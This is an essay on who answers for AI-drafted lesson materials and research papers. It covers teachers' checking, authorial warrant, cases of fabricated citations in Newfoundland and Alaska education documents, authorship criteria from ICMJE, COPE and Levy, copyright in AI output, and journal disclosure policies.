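The vendor has the most influence over how often errors occur. It picks the model, writes standing instructions that the teacher never sees, and decides whether the tool draws on a curriculum database. It can also compare thousands of outputs, which is how testers found harsher behaviour plans for pupils with Black-sounding names. But the vendor knows nothing about the teacher's class or town. Many vendors also rent their model from a company such as OpenAI and know little about how that company trained it.

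The education authority approves or buys the tools but almost never sees a lesson. As a large customer, it can ask for test results before it signs, which no single teacher can do.

The head teacher decides who teaches what and how much planning time each teacher gets. Unlike the vendor, the head also knows when a historian is covering physics.

The teacher reviews the work last, knows the pupils, and can throw the worksheet away, but often knows the least of the four about how the software works and where it tends to fail.

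Vendors commonly warn under the text box that AI can make mistakes. Matthias's candle example helps show why this transfers less responsibility than it might seem to. A manual shifts responsibility to operators because it describes what the machine will do. Teachers learn from the warning that some answers will be wrong, but not which ones. The warning is a good reason to blame a teacher who checks nothing, but it doesn't excuse a vendor that knew its tool was bad at local figures and didn't say so.

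The teacher should have looked up the daylight figures. If the head gave a historian five new physics lessons in a week with no extra planning time, the head is also at fault, but that doesn't reduce the teacher's responsibility.

### When "the teacher checked it" means something

Schools and vendors rely on the teacher's check as the main safeguard. This check works when the teacher has time to do it, can recognise an error or compare the text with a source other than the model, and is free to change or drop the material. A physics teacher who reads through a worksheet on the seasons, ready to correct it, meets these conditions even if the reading takes four minutes.

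A history teacher covering a physics class lacks the knowledge to check the physics in an AI-drafted worksheet, but can check its spelling, length and format. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't help much, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. A web page that the chatbot found can help if the teacher opens it.

Matthias also says that supervision fails when the machine works too fast for a person to follow. A lesson-planning tool is a less extreme case than a nuclear power plant, one of his examples, but a teacher who uses it to produce every worksheet at five reading levels has five times as much to read.

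In either situation the check becomes a formality, and paperwork can hide this. If a school adds the line "I have reviewed this material" to its planning form, it will learn who ticked the box but not whether they reviewed the material.

### Authorial warrant and cognitive delegation

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) tries to define what a researcher must retain when AI does part of the work, starting from authorial warrant, which is a contributor's ability to understand, justify and defend each claim within their own contribution. As a practical test, the contributor should be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without offering the model's output as sufficient justification for it.

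An author needs warrant only for their own contribution. In a paper with forty authors, the statistician needs it for the statistics but not for the laboratory work. Mirończuk takes this from Levy (2024), *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, which points out that in large collaborations often nobody can answer for the whole paper.

Delegation to AI can be routine or cognitive. Routine delegation, such as formatting or ordinary language editing, doesn't normally affect the substance of a judgement. Delegation is cognitive when a researcher uses an output as a basis for choosing, interpreting, deciding or justifying something, so that it shapes what the paper claims. The same request can be either. Asking a model for a list of possible references is routine if the researcher reads each one and searches elsewhere as well, but cognitive if the researcher relies on the list to decide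 which studies count.

Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation if the researcher evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, such as running tests on code or opening the source behind a citation. The researcher need not be able to produce the result from scratch. Even a good evaluation doesn't guarantee warrant. Warrant is easiest to see when the researcher answers questions in a thesis defence, a reply to reviewers, or a conversation with a colleague who asks why they chose one method over another.

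AI-written code may silently drop every pupil with a missing test score from an education researcher's analysis. How to treat missing scores is a substantive choice, so leaving it to the AI is cognitive delegation, even if the researcher thought of it as typing. Even without being a good programmer, the researcher has to know that the choice exists, count the pupils before and after the analysis, and be able to say why leaving some out is defensible.

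The distinction is hard to rely on because researchers must apply it to themselves. Someone who doesn't know that missing scores are an issue will sincerely report that the model only did the coding. Mirończuk recognises that cognitive delegation can go unnoticed, and suggests training, supervision and live questioning without AI to reveal it. Mirończuk also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether these measures work.

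Some evidence suggests that the order of work matters. Mirończuk cites an experiment by Wong and Qiu in which people who developed their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best when they later had to work alone. In a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a language model were less able to quote what they had just written. Neither study involved experienced researchers or teachers. Still, a five-minute sketch of a lesson before opening the planning tool takes little work and gives the teacher something of their own to compare with the draft.

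### Does warrant carry over to a lesson?

Mirończuk lists six research tasks that people delegate, each with its own way of checking. All six have a rough counterpart in the seasons lesson.

| Task the model takes on | How a researcher keeps warrant, according to Mirończuk | What the teacher might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Language and editing | Compare versions for a change in meaning | Does the simpler wording still make the tilt the cause? |
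| Finding sources | Check every citation against its source | Have I opened the website the sheet recommends? |
| Programming and analysis | Test, review, compare with reference data | Have I worked through the answer key myself? |
| Interpretation | Consider other interpretations | Does the model's explanation of this wrong answer fit what the pupil did? |
| Choice of method | Be able to defend it | Why a lamp and a globe for this class, and not a video? |
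| Framing the problem | Reconstruct the assumptions oneself | Is this the idea I want them to leave with? |

The transfer is simple for facts. The daylight figure is a claim, and the teacher had no grounds for it. But asking teachers to work everything out for themselves would be too strict. Most people who teach that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees have never measured it. They rely on books, which other people have checked and can answer for. A sensible rule for teachers is that every doubtful fact should rest on something other than the model.

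A lesson also includes choices that aren't claims, and the account of responsibility has to cover them. Many pupils believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, though it is nearest in early January. A worksheet containing only true statements could still strengthen this mistake if it included a diagram with a greatly stretched orbit. The teacher needs a reason for using that diagram with these pupils, and the model can't supply one because it has had no contact with them.

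Teachers delegate their thinking to AI more often than they probably realize. A teacher who asks for "a fifty-minute lesson on the seasons" lets the AI choose the order of ideas, the examples and the emphasis.

Pupils may test a teacher's warrant sooner than reviewers test a researcher's, by asking "why?" during the lesson. But warrant doesn't make a lesson good, because a teacher can defend every statement and choice and still bore the class. Mirończuk's test can therefore supplement evidence about what pupils learn but can't replace it.

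### The Newfoundland and Labrador Education Accord

Two education departments have published documents with fabricated references, and they handled responsibility for the errors very differently. The first was in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which released a ten-year plan for its schools and universities in August 2025. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) names Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at the province's Memorial University, as the plan's leaders. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), the 418-page plan took 18 months and made 110 recommendations, including teaching pupils and teachers about the ethics of AI.

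Two weeks later the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the sources did not exist. One was a film whose details matched a made-up example in a university's guide to citing sources.

The education minister, Bernard Davis, dismissed the idea that AI had played any part. He told reporters it was "preposterous" to think someone had simply typed in a request for an accord with 450 citations (VOCM, 2025). The government confirmed that the sources were false, and Davis maintained that they had not affected the recommendations. The professors told CBC that they didn't know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government".

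After an election, the new government's education department said that inaccurate references "generated by AI" were unacceptable, contradicting Davis, and hinted that the fault lay inside government. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the department had taken down the $755,000 document, hired an outside firm to check every reference, and postponed the corrected version from autumn to the new year. By then the news site had also found at least four false citations in a $1.6 million health staffing plan the consultancy Deloitte had written for the province.

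The department accepted responsibility in the sense that it paid to put things right, but nobody explained how fifteen invented sources got into the text, and no individual admitted to adding them. Somebody pasted those references in and could have looked them up, so this was not a case of Matthias's gap. It was the older problem of many hands. There was no record of who had changed the document and when, and keeping one is a long-established solution.

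Teachers no longer quite trusted the plan for their own schools. Dale Lambe, president of the Newfoundland and Labrador Teachers' Association, said in *NLTA concerned with recent information surrounding Education Accord NL* (2025) that members had taken part "in good faith".

### The Alaska phone resolution

In Alaska, one official did give an account. In autumn 2024 the Alaska Beacon, a news site, reported that a draft resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools cited academic studies that did not exist, though the journals named were real. The state education department had posted the draft online before a state board of education meeting, without mentioning AI.

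A spokesperson at first called the references placeholders. The education commissioner, Deena Bishop, then said they belonged to a first draft and that she had used generative AI to create the citations. She said she had noticed the mistake and sent board members corrected citations before the meeting. The board adopted the resolution. The Beacon found that the corrected version still contained faulty references left over from the AI draft.

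Unlike anyone in Newfoundland, Bishop answered for the error by saying what she had done and why. But she had also corrected her own error, in a hurry, and the correction failed. Board members had the document too, but could fairly assume that the department had read the studies it cited.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Teachers could object that all this checking removes the reason for using AI, and in some cases they would be right. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that planning the seasons lesson by hand takes 45 minutes and drafting it with AI, including some editing, takes 15. If the worksheet and answer key contain 20 factual statements and each takes two minutes to look up, checking them all takes 40 minutes. The lesson then takes 55 minutes to prepare, ten more than without AI.

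Now suppose that 16 of the statements are standard school science, which the model gets wrong one time in a hundred, and the other four are local or unusual figures, which it gets wrong one time in four. On average the sheet contains 0.16 errors of the first kind and one of the second. Checking only the four risky statements takes eight minutes and finds about 86% of the errors, and the teacher still saves 22 minutes. Checking the other 16 would take another 32 minutes and would find an error on about one worksheet in six.

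The calculation assumes that the teacher knows the subject well enough to tell which statements are risky. A historian covering physics often doesn't. A school can get round this by having a specialist check a worksheet once for everyone who will use it. If five teachers share the sheet, even the full 40-minute check works out at eight minutes per teacher.

The harm an error would do matters as much as its likelihood. The quantities in a chemistry practical are worth checking every time, even if the model is nearly always right. A clumsy crossword clue can be fixed if a pupil complains.

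The objection that checking takes too long mostly fails for a policy document or a research paper. Confirming that all 450 of the accord's references exist would have taken about 22 hours at three minutes each, or three working days in a project of 18 months. Spot checks would not have been enough, because with 15 false references among 450, someone who opened ten at random would have had about a 70% chance of finding none of them.

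## Who is the author of a text that AI drafted?

A teacher can correct an error on a worksheet without settling who wrote it, but a research paper has to name its authors. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several research teams listed it as a co-author. Most journals now forbid this, according to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026). The ban doesn't explain why a model that analysed the data and drafted the text shouldn't be listed as an author, or whether a researcher who only prompted it should be.

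### What makes someone an author

Many journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
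3. final approval of the version for publication
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part receives a proper investigation and an answer

Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts of the work, and trust their co-authors' integrity. Contributors who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements, as does anyone who only raised the money, provided general supervision of the research group or corrected the English.

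Under these rules an author does not have to write anything, because critical review can replace drafting. The education researcher designed the homework study and wrote the manuscript, so the researcher clearly qualifies as an author. A person who polished the English would get an acknowledgement. A person who wrote the analysis code might well have earned a place on the byline if they had also reviewed and approved the paper, but the model that wrote the code does not get one.

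The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and good practice, says that AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). They also aren't legal persons, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship for much the same reason.

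The point about legal status depends on current law. Legislators have long treated companies as legal persons and could one day do something similar for AI systems. Resnik and colleagues think this would change little, since a practice can be legal without being ethical. COPE's argument therefore depends mostly on responsibility.

### Levy's objection

COPE argues that an AI can't be an author because an author must be able to take responsibility for the submitted work, which an AI can't do. The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that an AI can't take responsibility, but denies that an author must be able to.

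Levy takes COPE to mean answerability, which for a paper is the ability to defend its conclusions and methods. Many human authors can't do this for the whole paper. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor who ran one site of an international trial may have nothing useful to say about the rest of it. Lead authors often rely on analyses they aren't trained to assess, so in a large collaboration there may be nobody who can answer for everything. Some sciences also use computer models that have grown over many years in ways no one can now reconstruct.

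Journals still list these people as authors. Levy concludes that authorship in the sciences doesn't require answerability for the whole paper, despite what COPE and ICMJE say. Levy had gone further a few months earlier in the blog post *AI Authorship*, calling it "arbitrary to require it of machines".

ICMJE could reply that it asks for less than this, and that an author need only be able to arrange a proper check of any part that comes into question. Levy thinks that is too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the research could do it. But ICMJE requires authors to meet all four of its criteria, and the coordinator made no substantial contribution to the study. The accountability criterion can therefore be modest without allowing people who shouldn't be authors to qualify.

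Levy gives journals three options. They could drop the accountability requirement and list everyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, which might mean listing AI systems too. They could apply ICMJE's criteria strictly and move the many researchers who don't meet them into a lesser category, "authorship-lite", though a very large study might then have no full author. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy thinks this last option would change current practice least, since the researchers journals now list already seem to meet it. It would also exclude AI systems, because they can't answer even for their own part.

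Levy's objection succeeds against COPE's wording, but it gives much weaker support to AI authorship. A statistician who can't defend a paper's hypothesis can still defend its statistics, and a university can discipline a statistician who invents them. The model can't be held responsible in this way for any part of the paper.

### The reply to Levy

The wording of ICMJE's accountability criterion was causing problems long before chatbots. Gert Helgesson, a research ethicist, and Stefan Eriksson found three possible readings of it (The Ethics Blog, 2018). Helgesson returned to the subject in 2024 in a reply to Levy, written with William Bülow. The philosopher Pär Segerdahl summarises the exchange on The Ethics Blog.

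Helgesson and Bülow think the existing rule obviously makes authors responsible only for their own part of a study, so it needs no reform. On their reading, authors answer for the part they understand and are competent to judge. If they suspect a mistake or misconduct in another part, they must also speak up and help get it investigated, both before and after publication.

Kiermer and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, recommend much the same, but add that at least some authors must make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and the answers documented. Without this requirement, forty authors could each answer only for their own part of a paper while nobody checked whether the parts fitted together.

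An AI agent can already raise suspicions about research, for example by spotting an anomaly in a dataset and emailing the editor, but it can't have a duty to do so. Resnik and colleagues compare AI research systems to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent who wasn't watching is to blame, because a three-year-old can't yet act on moral principles. They argue that AI research systems also cause things to happen without being moral agents, since there is too little evidence that these systems have such things as consciousness, self-awareness or the capacity for guilt.

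Resnik and colleagues admit that philosophers dispute whether AI lacks moral agency, but journals can refuse to list a model as an author without settling that question. A journal can ban a dishonest author for five years and a university can dismiss them, but neither penalty would affect a model. This reason for excluding models is harder to dispute than their lack of moral agency.

Segerdahl doubts that ChatGPT makes intellectual contributions, because it can't critically assess its own ideas. Results from the autumn of 2026 make this view hard to defend. When a model settles a mathematical question that people have worked on for decades, the answer is an intellectual contribution whatever produced it, so the case against AI authorship now has to rest on accountability.

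### The researcher who prompts and writes nothing

Even if a model can't be an author, the person who prompted it might be. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Authorship Without Writing*, using an example with two fictional professors.

Professor Smith gives a junior researcher called Charlie a thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative references. Charlie writes a draft. Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the citations before adding her name as senior author. Professor Jones follows the same steps with a language model instead of Charlie, then submits the paper as sole author and states what the model did.

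They argue that Smith is an author, and that Jones is too because she made the same contribution, although she hasn't written a word.

Smith meets ICMJE's criteria. She supplied the idea, reviewed the draft critically, approved the final version and accepted accountability by signing. Requiring authors to write some of the text would exclude her, but it would also exclude thousands of others. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination in the journal *Anaesthesia* had more than 15,000 co-authors, and most of them can't have written any of it.

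Hurshman and colleagues argue that Jones is an author even if there are good reasons not to work like Jones. If professors replace their junior colleagues with software, those colleagues lose a mentor and perhaps a job, and a university could reasonably discourage the practice for that reason. The argument is also limited to research. Much of a poet's work is finding the words, so a poet who worked like Jones would have a weaker claim to authorship.

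In *Co-Authoring with AI*, Zhou (2026), a physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes writing a computational physics paper with a language model. The model organised the text and produced the prose, while Zhou enforced the physical logic, kept the tone diplomatic and anticipated the reviewers' criticisms.

The analogy is strongest as a demand for consistency. A professor who signs a postdoc's draft without having written any of it can't consistently dismiss Jones for writing nothing. The analogy is weaker on accountability, because two people worked on Smith's paper. If a reviewer asks why the paper cites an obscure study, Charlie can explain. Jones has nobody to ask, so she has to be able to vouch for everything herself.

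Hurshman and colleagues concede this, and add that if Jones manages it, she may be more of an author than Smith. But that makes the resemblance to Smith less important, because Jones needs to do more checking than Smith does. She is an author because she understands the paper and can defend it, which is close to what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

Checking the argument is hard when the text is fluent. Kato, who writes in English as an additional language, reports in *An author's approval has a history* (2026) that AI sometimes improves the writing and weakens the argument. A tired author who reads for style will approve both changes.

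Jones also supplied a thesis, a structure and references. Someone who types "write a paper on homework feedback" and signs the result has supplied almost nothing. To decide who counts as an author, Earp, Schuklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, suggest imagining the same contribution in an all-human team. They ask whether the person's originality, skill, well-directed effort and connection to the intellectual substance would have counted as substantial by the standards of the field. A professor who said "write a paper on homework feedback" to a postdoc and then changed three commas would not deserve authorship, so the person who typed it into an AI doesn't either.

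The test gives sensible answers when the facts are known. But an editor who has only the finished paper can't apply it, because the text may be the same whether or not Jones was careful.

### Credit for Jones

Jones, who worked with a model, is listed as sole author, while Smith, who did the same work with Charlie, shares the credit. Hiring committees that count bylines will rate Jones higher. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they don't recommend a policy. A statement of who did what would correct the record without naming an author that can't take responsibility for the work, but it wouldn't help much with a committee that reads only the names.

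*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that people tend to give an AI system part of the credit for good work while leaving the user with all the blame for bad work. This is less unfair than it sounds, because people who pass on work they didn't make have long been in this position. A newspaper editor who prints a false story takes the blame for it and shares the praise for a good one with the reporter.

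### When nobody qualifies

In the most extreme case, the model chooses the question, does the analysis and writes the paper, and the human reads it and suggests a few small changes. The model can't be an author under ICMJE's rules, and the human hasn't contributed enough to be one. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem.

Their solution is for the human to do more, ideally by taking part in the key decisions from the start. Failing that, the researcher could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce part of the work. These steps would improve many papers. But if the extra work adds nothing to the result, it only helps the researcher earn a place on the byline.

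Ryan (2026) argues in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* that a scholar who lists themselves as author of an AI-generated text makes a false or very misleading claim, even if they disclose the tool, because they didn't do the research. Ryan proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report, in which the scholar is the author of a report on what the model found and how. The scholar would keep and submit the prompts, check the references and answer the reviewers. According to The Ethics Blog, Bülow makes a similar distinction between the "intellectually invested author" and the "rapporteur".

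Ryan's proposal would give readers an accurate account of who did what, which is an advantage. But it would depend on researchers choosing the humbler label when the ordinary one brings more credit and nobody can easily tell which one is accurate.

Other writers accept that such texts have no author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) attributes this view to the philosophers Irmak and Nawar. The view may be the most accurate description of a text that nobody shaped, but it leaves a journal with no one to contact when the results turn out to be wrong.

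### Schuklenk's guarantor

In 2026, Earp and colleagues invited commentaries on authorship and generative AI in *JME Practical Bioethics*, a companion to the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They think generative AI will force academics to separate the functions that authorship now combines, and that different kinds of output may need different criteria. Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, replied that editors shouldn't worry at all about who composed a text.

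Schuklenk argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that journals exist to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers because the names have no bearing on the merits. Editors have never been able to verify who wrote the sentences, since self-reports can't be checked and AI-text detectors are unreliable. Some people now send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week on unrelated topics, and disclose the AI's part fully, partly or not at all.

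Schuklenk argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. The guarantor takes on this duty by submitting the paper, however it was produced. Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and colleagues proposed guarantors well before generative AI. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* already names a guarantor, so Levy's article, which argues against requiring responsibility for a whole paper, ends with a statement that Levy is "solely responsible for the overall content".

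Schuklenk's position is the easiest to put into practice. It removes the "no eligible authors" problem, because a person can guarantee a paper without having written it. It also fits ICMJE's rules better than one might expect, since editors don't decide who qualifies as an author and the institution where the work took place investigates disputes.

However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the author's checking. Someone who submits three manuscripts a week has about thirteen working hours for each, which is enough to confirm that the references exist but hardly enough to read them. The threat of punishment works only if someone finds the error, and reviewers often don't. The signature could easily become a formality, like a box on a planning form that a teacher ticks without reading the worksheet.

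Schuklenk also leaves it to universities and funders to assign credit, though they know less about a paper's origins than the journal does. Resnik and colleagues point out that journals have never been able to reliably detect ghost authors, such as paid writers left off the byline, and that this didn't make ghost authorship acceptable. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) asks whether undisclosed AI drafting is a modern form of ghost authorship. Resnik and colleagues reject the comparison because a ghost author is a person with a claim to credit. Even so, undisclosed AI drafting can mislead a hiring committee.

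In a joint article, Schuklenk and Earp support detailed disclosure where AI analysed data, wrote code or synthesised the literature, because readers need that information to judge the result. It is therefore defensible for an editor to ignore whether AI wrote a paper's prose, but it would be a mistake to ignore whether AI wrote the code that may have dropped forty pupils from the homework study.

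### Papers signed by a model

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by its model, Claude. It settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem by showing that not every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space in place. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

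Anthropic's signature doesn't follow the rules of ICMJE and COPE, but those rules don't bind a company posting mathematics. The signature is arguably more honest than a byline naming only the researchers who confirmed the proof. They didn't conceive it, so they have a weaker claim to authorship than Professor Jones, and listing only their names would have been the kind of claim that Ryan calls misleading.

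Accountability also matters less here than in most research, because anyone can check the proof and proof-checking software has done so. Readers don't have to trust the author about the theorem, but they still have to trust somebody about the rest of the text. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) cites earlier work on AI-assisted mathematics by Feng and colleagues, who held that human authors remain necessary because they answer for the exposition and for crediting other people's ideas correctly. Proof-checking software can't check whether a proof's central idea was new.

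*Artificial Organisations* took the opposite course from Anthropic. The researchers' AI system composed this paper about itself, and they kept their own names on it. The paper opens with their account of directing the system over about 500 separate composition projects, correcting errors and choosing which ideas deserved attention. Their work is probably a substantial contribution under Earp and colleagues' test.

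OpenAI had released mathematics on a much larger scale two months before Anthropic's paper. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (*New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

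The other 55% are about 400 manuscripts. A mathematician who spent one working day on each would need more than a year and a half to get through them. Someone who typed one prompt per problem is not an author in Hurshman and colleagues' sense, and it's hard to see who could personally guarantee the whole set.

OpenAI corrected the record within a day, which is what accountability is supposed to achieve. A company can therefore be a guarantor of sorts, but Schuklenk asks for a named individual with a professional reputation to lose. If one of the remaining manuscripts is wrong, the error will mostly harm the mathematicians who build on it.

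A model's signature also identifies less than a person's. Anthropic gives the name Claude to a series of models, and this proof came from one that the public can't use. *AICID* (2026) proposes unique identifiers for AI systems that do research, because publication databases don't show whether an author is a person, and readers can't trace an AI author to whoever ran it. Resnik and colleagues would accept such an identifier if it worked like a microscope's serial number, showing which instrument a scientist had used while the scientist remained the author.

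### Whose worksheet is it?

Almost none of this applies to a department's shared folder, where borrowing is normal. A pupil learns just as much about the seasons from a diagram the teacher copied from a textbook, and a teacher can judge whether a worksheet is good enough to use without settling who its author is.

Names still matter. If the science teacher saves the seasons worksheet in the folder under their own initials, the colleague next door will assume that someone who knows the subject has checked the answer key. The name serves much the same purpose as that of Schuklenk's guarantor. Colleagues care more about who checked the figures and whom to ask about them than about who wrote the questions. A teacher who hasn't checked the daylight figures should write "answers not checked" at the top, whether the figures came from a model or from memory.

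Teachers also thank and admire one another for good material. *Owning what one did not make* distinguishes an unsupported claim to be a work's sole creator from a supported claim to have edited it, even when the person did the same thing in both cases. "Adapted and checked by" accurately describes what the science teacher did, while "By" would overstate it.

Who wrote a lesson plan matters more when the plan is used to assess the teacher. A trainee hands in lesson plans so that a tutor can see how the trainee thinks, and an experienced teacher may use a unit of work to apply for promotion. In these cases the plan is evidence of the teacher's own judgement, much as a byline is for a researcher. A trainee who submits a lightly edited AI draft has misled the assessor, even though the same draft would have been acceptable to teach from.

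AI also makes it harder to credit the right person. A teacher who takes a worksheet from a colleague knows where it came from, but a model may put another teacher's idea into a worksheet without any sign of its source. Earp and colleagues call this the "provenance problem" in research, and it applies equally to classroom activities.

### Selling lessons

Some teachers sell their material to other teachers on websites such as Teachers Pay Teachers, so it matters to them whether anyone can own a worksheet that AI drafted.

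The most useful guide in the United States is the Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It concludes that existing law can handle the question and that copyright protects only what a human has expressed. Authors can use AI as a tool without losing their copyright. But with current systems, prompts alone, however detailed, don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Generating new versions until one looks right doesn't change this, because the user chooses among the results but doesn't determine their expression.

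A person can still own their contribution. If they give the AI text they wrote and that text remains recognisable in the output, they keep their copyright in it. They can also own creative changes they make to AI output, and a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated pieces. The Office decides case by case.

This follows the distinction between drafting and refining fairly closely. A worksheet that the teacher wrote and ChatGPT translated into Spanish still contains the teacher's expression, but the seasons worksheet contains little of it. The teacher might own the two rewritten questions, if they are original enough, and perhaps the selection and order of the activities. Anyone may copy the rest.

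A teacher who sells a hundred worksheets straight from a chatbot can therefore do little to stop a buyer from reselling them. Under its terms, a company such as OpenAI can transfer its rights in the output to the user, but not a copyright that never existed. Buyers could have generated the worksheets themselves for nothing, so they are mainly paying for someone to have checked them, and unchecked worksheets are worth little.

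Professor Jones contributed a thesis, an outline and criticism, which count towards authorship in a medical journal under the ICMJE criteria. But copyright protects expression, not ideas, so under US law she probably isn't the author of the text. Other people could reprint her paper, though they would still commit plagiarism if they passed it off as their own.

The two systems may nevertheless share a basic idea. In *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, Moruzzi (2026) argues that copyright law already treats authorship as a status that carries responsibility, and that this status requires intentional agency, guided control and expression directed at others. On this reading, the rule that authors must be human stands in for a requirement that they have those capacities. People who use AI can still be authors, but some AI outputs have no author.

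Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 provided that the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements needed to create it. A teacher who prompted a chatbot might qualify. The British government has since consulted on abolishing the rule, so relying on it would be risky for anyone selling such work.

### What belongs to the school

A teacher who writes a worksheet may still not be free to sell it, because the employer may own the copyright. Under US copyright law, an employer counts as the author of anything an employee makes within the scope of the job, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing. In *Shaul v. Cherry Valley-Springfield Central School District* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a New York teacher's tests, quizzes and homework problems belonged to the school district. In the UK, too, the employer normally owns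 the copyright in work an employee makes in the course of the job.

Many universities let academics keep the copyright in their articles and teaching notes, and some American judges have suggested that academic writing is an exception to the employer's claim to copyright. Schoolteachers have less custom to rely on, and ownership of their work usually depends on their contract or local policy.

The school probably owns the copyright in a worksheet that the science teacher writes without AI for their own class, but if a model drafts the worksheet, most of the text may have no copyright. In that case, neither the school nor the teacher has an exclusive right to that text. The teacher's employment contract may also forbid selling material prepared for the job, even if AI wrote it, so a teacher who plans to sell teaching materials online should read the contract before the chatbot's terms of use.

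## What do journals, universities and funders require?

Before publishing the homework study, the researcher has to tell the journal that AI summarised the literature, polished the English and wrote the code, or confirm that the journal doesn't require disclosure. A funder or university may also ask about AI use. Nearly all of these bodies hold people responsible for what AI produces, but they differ on how much AI help they allow and how much of it researchers must report.

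### From a ban to a list of uses

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp published an editorial called "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". According to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, Thorp barred text, figures and images made by AI tools and said that breaking the rule would be scientific misconduct, no different from plagiarism or altering images.

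Most other publishers let authors use AI if they reported it. *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, from *Kairos*, an online journal of rhetoric and technology, compares publishers' early rules. *Nature*, Oxford University Press and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* wanted a note in the methods section or somewhere similar, while the entry for the *Science* journals reads "AI-generated text is not allowed." In February 2023, COPE also told authors to state in the methods section which tool they had used and how, whether for writing, images or data.

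The ban at *Science* lasted ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that from 16 November 2023 authors could use AI in their research or as a writing aid. They had to mention it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and give details in the methods section, including the full prompt. The Science journals now have separate rules for different uses of AI, and they require the model's name and version for most uses that authors must declare.

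Some universities' advice is out of date. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* describes *Science* as completely banning AI-generated text, although the university wrote the guide after the ban had ended.

Other publishers have also loosened their rules. Guidance from Stony Brook University (2025) quotes Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, as allowing AI in writing "only to improve the language and readability" of a paper. By August 2026 Elsevier also accepted its use for summarising literature, identifying research gaps and generating ideas, according to Zhang (2026), writing for the publisher in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. The American Physical Society, which publishes major physics journals, used to allow AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing, according to the publishing news service Knowledgespeak.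 Since June 2026 it has allowed more, but authors must report the tool and version, what it did, the instructions they gave it and how they checked the result.

### The rules that medical journals share

ICMJE added a Section V on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Authors also have to find and cite the proper sources for anything AI took from other people's work, get permission where they need it, and make sure there is no plagiarism.

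ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to ask about AI use at submission, and authors to describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. If the researcher's AI-generated summary credits a 2019 trial with an improvement in reading, the paper must cite the trial itself, so someone has to read it.

ICMJE does not clearly exempt language editing from disclosure. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* calls AI spell-checking and grammar correction "generally viewed as acceptable", but also tells authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. ICMJE warns editors that some authors won't admit to using AI when asked.

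According to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* (2024), AI help with writing should be disclosed in the acknowledgements, and help with collecting data or making figures in the methods section. COPE put all of these disclosures in the methods section, so a journal that follows both bodies has to choose where to put those about writing.

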